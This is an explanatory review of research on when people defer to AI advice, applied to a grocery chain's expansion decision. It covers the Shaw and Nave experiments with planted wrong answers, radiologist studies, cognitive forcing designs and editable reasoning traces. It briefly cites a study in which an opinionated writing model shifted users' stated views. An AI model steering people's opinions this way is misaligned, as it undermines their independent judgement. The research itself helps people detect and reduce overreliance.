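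The consultants are an exception, because using GPT-4 made them worse at the brand case even though they were better at it than GPT-4 was. This may be because each consultant made only one choice, on a case that the researchers knew GPT-4 would get wrong. Someone identifying many birds can correct the AI on some and accept its answer on others. A board deciding whether to enter a country also makes one choice, so it can't rely on good and bad advice averaging out.

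In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did worse on decisions than the better of the two working alone (−0.27), but slightly better on creative tasks (+0.19, which could be due to chance). This pattern fits the consultants' results with shoes and brands, and suggests that the grocery chain would gain more from using AI to develop a franchise proposal than to help choose between the franchise and the ten sites.

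The two analyses differ on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, working with an AI improved people's performance more when the AI gave an explanation. The 2026 result supports showing some reasoning, but the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat all such comparisons as exploratory. They don't report that explanations helped people and AI together do better than the better of the two alone.

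### Dividing the work

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that it may be better to give the AI only the parts of a task that it does clearly better, but only three experiments had tried this by then. By 2026, there was enough evidence to compare the two approaches, and experiments that divided the work had better results on both measures. Again, this doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the better results. Among the consultants using GPT-4, those who kept the core analysis for themselves made the most accurate recommendations, but this doesn't prove causation either.

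For the border plan, the AI might forecast rents and draft the customs timetable, while the finance team uses the loyalty-card records to estimate how many sales the border stores would lose. The team would review the AI's forecasts only if it had information the AI lacked. In the Kickstarter tournament, managers and models had the same information, so the managers had little to add except their judgement. The chain's managers have their own sales records, which gives them a better chance of improving on the AI.

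The right comparison also depends on which part of the decision is being evaluated. The owners can't hand over the choice between dividends and growth, so the chain only needs to know whether AI helps them make it better than they would alone. An AI could produce the rent forecast by itself, so the chain should compare the finance team's forecast with the AI's. If it runs a three-month contest between the two, it could also enter the AI's forecasts with the team's adjustments to see whether the adjustments help.

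## When do people defer to the AI, and what reduces it?

The finance team can improve on an AI's forecasts only if it examines them, but people often accept an AI's answer without examining it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this "cognitive surrender", as distinct from cognitive offloading, in which people give a tool part of a task but stay in charge of the reasoning. For example, the head of strategy is offloading when they have the AI add up the rents for ten sites, and surrendering when they accept its recommendation to lease the sites without asking why.

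### Trick questions with a chatbot to hand

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

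A chatbot built on GPT-4o appeared beside each question, and participants could consult or ignore it. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short explanation. For comparison, some people in the first experiment had no chatbot, and everyone in the other two experiments answered one question without it.

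| Share of questions answered correctly | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit* | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per question* | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Experiment 3, no reward | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment 3, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

*The chatbot figures for experiment 2 cover only people who used it at least twice.

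In the first experiment, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by about 14 (15 in the paper's abstract) when it was wrong. People opened the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Confidence averaged 77% among people with the chatbot and 65% among those without it. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

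The time limit lowered accuracy with and without the chatbot. But frequent users who received right answers from it got 71% of questions right, more than twice the score of people working alone under the same limit. In a pooled analysis of all three experiments, people under time pressure corrected 6% of the wrong answers they received, compared with about 20% overall.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92% versus 88%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. They still followed most of the wrong answers. The experiment combined money with feedback, so we can't tell which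 helped.

People who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow a wrong answer. People who enjoy effortful thinking (a high "need for cognition") and people who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to. However, participants rated their trust in AI after answering the questions, so using the chatbot may have affected their ratings.

These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers planted the errors, made the chatbot wrong about half the time, and chose wrong answers that many people already find convincing. Following a wrong answer also doesn't prove that someone didn't think, since they may have considered the explanation and believed it.

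The chatbot helped a little on average. In the first experiment, people with access to it got about 51% of questions right across good and bad advice, compared with 46% for people without it. Many of those who copied a tempting wrong answer would probably have given the same answer without the chatbot. If people had responded the same way to a chatbot with a different error rate, access would have raised their accuracy as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time.

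### Do expertise and experience help?

Experts also defer to wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

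People also defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. The grocery chain can check a rent figure with one phone call, but it can't quickly check how a local competitor will respond to ten new stores, and the best answer may be that nobody knows. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know, even with a financial incentive to be accurate. The researchers had chosen questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so the effect might differ with a more reliable AI.

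Using an AI repeatedly doesn't necessarily teach people how far to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI. The AI was always right for some people and always wrong for others. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the accurate AI 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the inaccurate AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%.

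Participants generally trusted the AI at first and became more sceptical only when they saw it make mistakes. This is a problem for strategy work, where it may take years to learn whether an answer was correct. A three-month forecasting contest between the AI and the finance team would at least provide feedback on smaller predictions.

People may also trust an AI more without acting differently on its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, or decided without advice. They rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donation decisions were similar in all three groups. High trust ratings alone therefore don't show that users of a strategy tool are deferring to it.

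### When checking pays

Checking has a cost even if it takes no time, because people sometimes reject right answers. Suppose the AI gives the grocery chain a list of figures, each of which is right with probability *a*. The finance team checks them all and rejects a share *d* of the wrong figures and a share *f* of the right ones. It then works out the rejected figures again and gets each one right with probability *h*. The share of right figures at the end is:

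*a*(1 − *f*) + [*af* + (1 − *a*)*d*]*h*

The first part of the formula covers the correct figures that the team keeps, and the second covers the figures it rejects and then gets right on its own. If the team accepted every figure, the share would be *a*.

Suppose the team rejects half of the wrong figures (*d* = 0.5) and a tenth of the right ones (*f* = 0.1), and its replacements are right for 60% of the figures it rejects (*h* = 0.6). Checking then raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.762 with a weaker AI, but lowers it from 0.90 to 0.894 with a stronger one. The table also shows what happens if the team has better information, and if it replaces every right figure it rejects with a wrong one.

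| What the team does | AI right 70% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| Checks, and gets 60% of rejected figures right | 76.2% | 89.4% |
| Checks, and gets 95% of rejected figures right | 83.9% | 94.3% |
| Checks, gets 60% of rejected wrong figures right, but loses every right figure it rejects | 72.0% | 84.0% |

Checking improves accuracy only when *a* is below *dh* ÷ [*dh* + *f*(1 − *h*)]. That threshold is about 88% for the team that gets 60% of rejected figures right, and about 99% for a team that gets 95% of them right. A team with the loyalty-card records should therefore check the sales forecast even if the AI is usually very accurate, but a team with no special knowledge of customs rules may do better to accept the AI's timetable.

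When there are only two options, a manager who overrides the AI's correct choice ends up with the wrong one. In the Kickstarter tournament, the best model picked the more successful of two projects about 79% of the time. To do better, a manager would have had to override the model's wrong choices at nearly four times the rate of its right ones.

The formula leaves out several things that matter in practice:

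- It treats checking as free and all errors as equally costly. With the stronger AI, the team that gets 60% of rejected figures right would fix about three wrong figures in every 100 and spoil three or four right ones. That is still a good trade if one of the three is the demand forecast for ten leases.
- It uses the same rates for every figure. If the AI and the team struggle with the same questions, the team will be least able to correct the figures that the AI gets wrong.
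- It requires an estimate of how often the AI is right. The chain can make one for rents, but not for decisions about entering a country.

Deference can be reasonable. Shaw and Nave say surrender is "not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best choice. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), they apply this to structured, well-defined tasks in which AI is more accurate than people. The head of strategy would need evidence that a task is of this kind, such as the AI's record on similar forecasts, because a confident tone isn't evidence of accuracy.

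### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Much of the research on reducing deference builds on an experiment from before ChatGPT. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing with 199 people online. Participants looked at photos of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but a quarter of the time it failed to recognise the ingredient that needed replacing.

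Some people saw the AI's suggested ingredient and an explanation straight away. Others had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people using one of these three designs agreed with it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw it straight away. They also chose the right ingredient more often (27% versus 8%), but people without AI chose it 49% of the time on the same questions. None of the three designs was significantly better than the others.

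Overall, people chose the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since they did much better with forcing when the AI was wrong, these averages imply that they did slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72% without it. The designs therefore seem to have made people less likely to accept good advice as well as bad.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex. When they liked and trusted the system less, they tended to do better on the questions the AI got wrong, so a company that chose its tool by user satisfaction might pick one whose users catch fewer errors. On a stricter measure that also required choosing the best replacement, only people with a high need for cognition improved significantly on those questions.

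More recent evidence suggests that recording an answer first offers limited protection. Everyone in Jones and colleagues' experiments did so, but a consistently wrong AI still persuaded them almost half the time when they had no feedback. No group skipped this step, so it may have helped somewhat. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The designs were particularly ineffective among people with a low need for cognition.

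In strategy work, recording a view first also lets the board check the AI's influence later. If the directors write down their sales forecasts before they see the AI's, the board can compare the two and see how much the AI changed each director's forecast, which is hard to remember accurately.

### Giving a reason

Requiring people to explain each decision has produced better results. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested this with 129 students on a data science course. Each student wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1. Four were sound and four were deliberately flawed, including one that cited an invented theory. Half the students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, and the others also had to write a brief reason.

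| | Click only | Click and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |

The increase for sound suggestions could be due to chance, but students showed no sign of becoming more suspicious of suggestions in general. The requirement therefore improved discrimination, so by the formula it should help at any level of AI accuracy. Making students decide on each suggestion separately was not enough by itself. About 31% of those who only clicked accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32% of a third group that had an "accept all" option.

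Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the median time was about five minutes when they wrote reasons and two minutes when they didn't. Tao and colleagues can't say whether the benefit came from the reasons themselves, the extra time, or the hint that some suggestions might be bad.

Many of the reasons were also shallow, such as "worth adding". Of the students who rejected the invented theory, only 14 mentioned that it might be false, while 18 objected only that it didn't fit their argument. Those 18 would presumably have accepted an invented theory that supported them. The head of strategy could make this less likely by asking for a source or a calculation with each reason. Someone who wrote "demand looks strong" would then need to give a reason that the records support, such as "a third of sales at three border stores go to foreign customers".

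The wording of a prompt may matter too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained an error. Before giving their verdict, some people had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Others had to say what would happen if the most important step failed, and some did both. A comparison group just clicked "Proceed".

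People prompted to look for assumptions accepted significantly fewer flawed drafts than those given a "what if" prompt to consider what might fail. But neither group differed significantly from people who just clicked "Proceed", and combining the prompts didn't help. The paper's abstract says the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance", which is true only in comparison with the other prompts. None of the prompts significantly increased mental workload. Participants considered the "what if" prompt more helpful, although people who used it accepted flawed drafts most often.

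A further analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, appears to show that the assumptions prompt made people less accurate than no prompt. But it also reverses the difference between tasks with and without errors, so the researchers may have coded accuracy backwards. Until they clarify this, the experiment is weak evidence for choosing one prompt over another.

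### Showing evidence without a recommendation

A tool could also give people the evidence and leave the conclusion to them. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested something close to this with 400 people, who answered logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of objects in pictures. After giving their own answers, they received advice from GPT-4o that was wrong half the time. One group saw the usual recommendation with an explanation, and another saw the reasoning without a stated answer. A third group saw the usual advice with a reminder to verify it, and a fourth saw it with words highlighted where the model was uncertain.

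On the logic questions, withholding the answer made people better at resisting wrong advice, but they tended to accept less of the correct advice. Highlighting had the same effect. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between accepting correct and wrong advice. None of the changes improved that balance on the estimation task, and none significantly raised accuracy on either task.

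*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behaviour. That was true of the estimation task, but the simple reminder worked best on the logic questions. The reminder might stop working once people have seen it on every answer for a month.

Some evidence supports showing more of the AI's reasoning. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which complete solutions from an AI reduced reliance on wrong answers more than partial solutions did. In five other studies it cites, with 731 people in total, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A link to the relevant loyalty-card records would make checking easier in a way that ten more paragraphs about consumer demand would not.

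Tools should also leave contradictions visible. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. If the AI gives two different payback periods, the tool should highlight the conflict instead of hiding it in a summary. But *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that explanations and sources can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

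### Training

There is less evidence for training than for the other remedies. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that AI may help doctors more when they are also trained to use it. In the trial at Boston Consulting Group, by contrast, consultants who had been trained to use GPT-4 were no more accurate on the brand case than those who hadn't, and may have been less accurate.

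Training in writing prompts may raise people's expectations of the AI without teaching them to recognise its mistakes. Practice with immediate feedback seems more promising. Feedback helped people judge the AI in Jones and colleagues' experiments, as did feedback combined with payment in Shaw and Nave's. The grocery chain could have its analysts check old forecasts, some with planted errors, and show them the correct figure after each one. Nobody knows whether the benefit would carry over to a new decision without feedback.

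### Could editing a trace make people defer more?

Forcing designs and editable traces both make people do something before they accept an answer. But after spending an hour rearranging the AI's argument, the head of strategy may feel like its author and become less willing to doubt it, even if the edits never touched the sales figure that matters.

This is a conjecture, because none of the experiments on editing tools measured it. Hippo's users became more confident, and some became less cautious, but they may have understood the problem better. Managers using Aristotle became more optimistic even though they couldn't edit its reasoning, so having helped write a trace can't explain every rise in confidence or optimism.

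Tao and colleagues cite a writing study in which people felt less ownership of a text after accepting substantial contributions from an AI. Editing the AI's text might therefore restore some of that feeling, though the study didn't test edits to a trace. But they also cite an experiment in which people who wrote with an opinionated model shifted their stated views towards the model's. Someone could therefore feel that a strategy was their own when much of it came from the AI.

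A visible trace might encourage deference even without editing. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) makes a theoretical argument that displayed reasoning makes an AI seem like an authority with superior understanding, which leads people to defer. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a trace accepted more right answers but about the same share of wrong ones, so a trace doesn't always increase overreliance.

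Editing an AI's plans could also reduce deference. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software engineering students who felt they had given up their judgement over what the AI was doing. Their practices included editing the AI's plans before it wrote code and having it work in small steps they could test. These are the students' own accounts, so they don't show whether editing plans reduced deference or improved the code. Standard survey questions failed to detect this surrender, which emerged only when students described it in their own words, so a questionnaire about "control" could miss it in a strategy tool too.

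An experiment could test whether editing a trace gives people a sense of authorship that makes them less critical, or helps them understand it. Researchers would plant an error in one part of a trace and ask some participants to edit a different part. Each of the others would read a trace that someone else had already edited, with the changes marked, so that both groups saw the same text. If the editors felt more ownership and missed the planted error more often, that would support the worry about authorship. If they caught it more often, editing would probably be helping them to think.

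Until someone runs that experiment, an easy precaution is for the grocery chain's head of strategy to edit the trace, then give the resulting plan and the underlying records to a colleague who didn't help with the editing.
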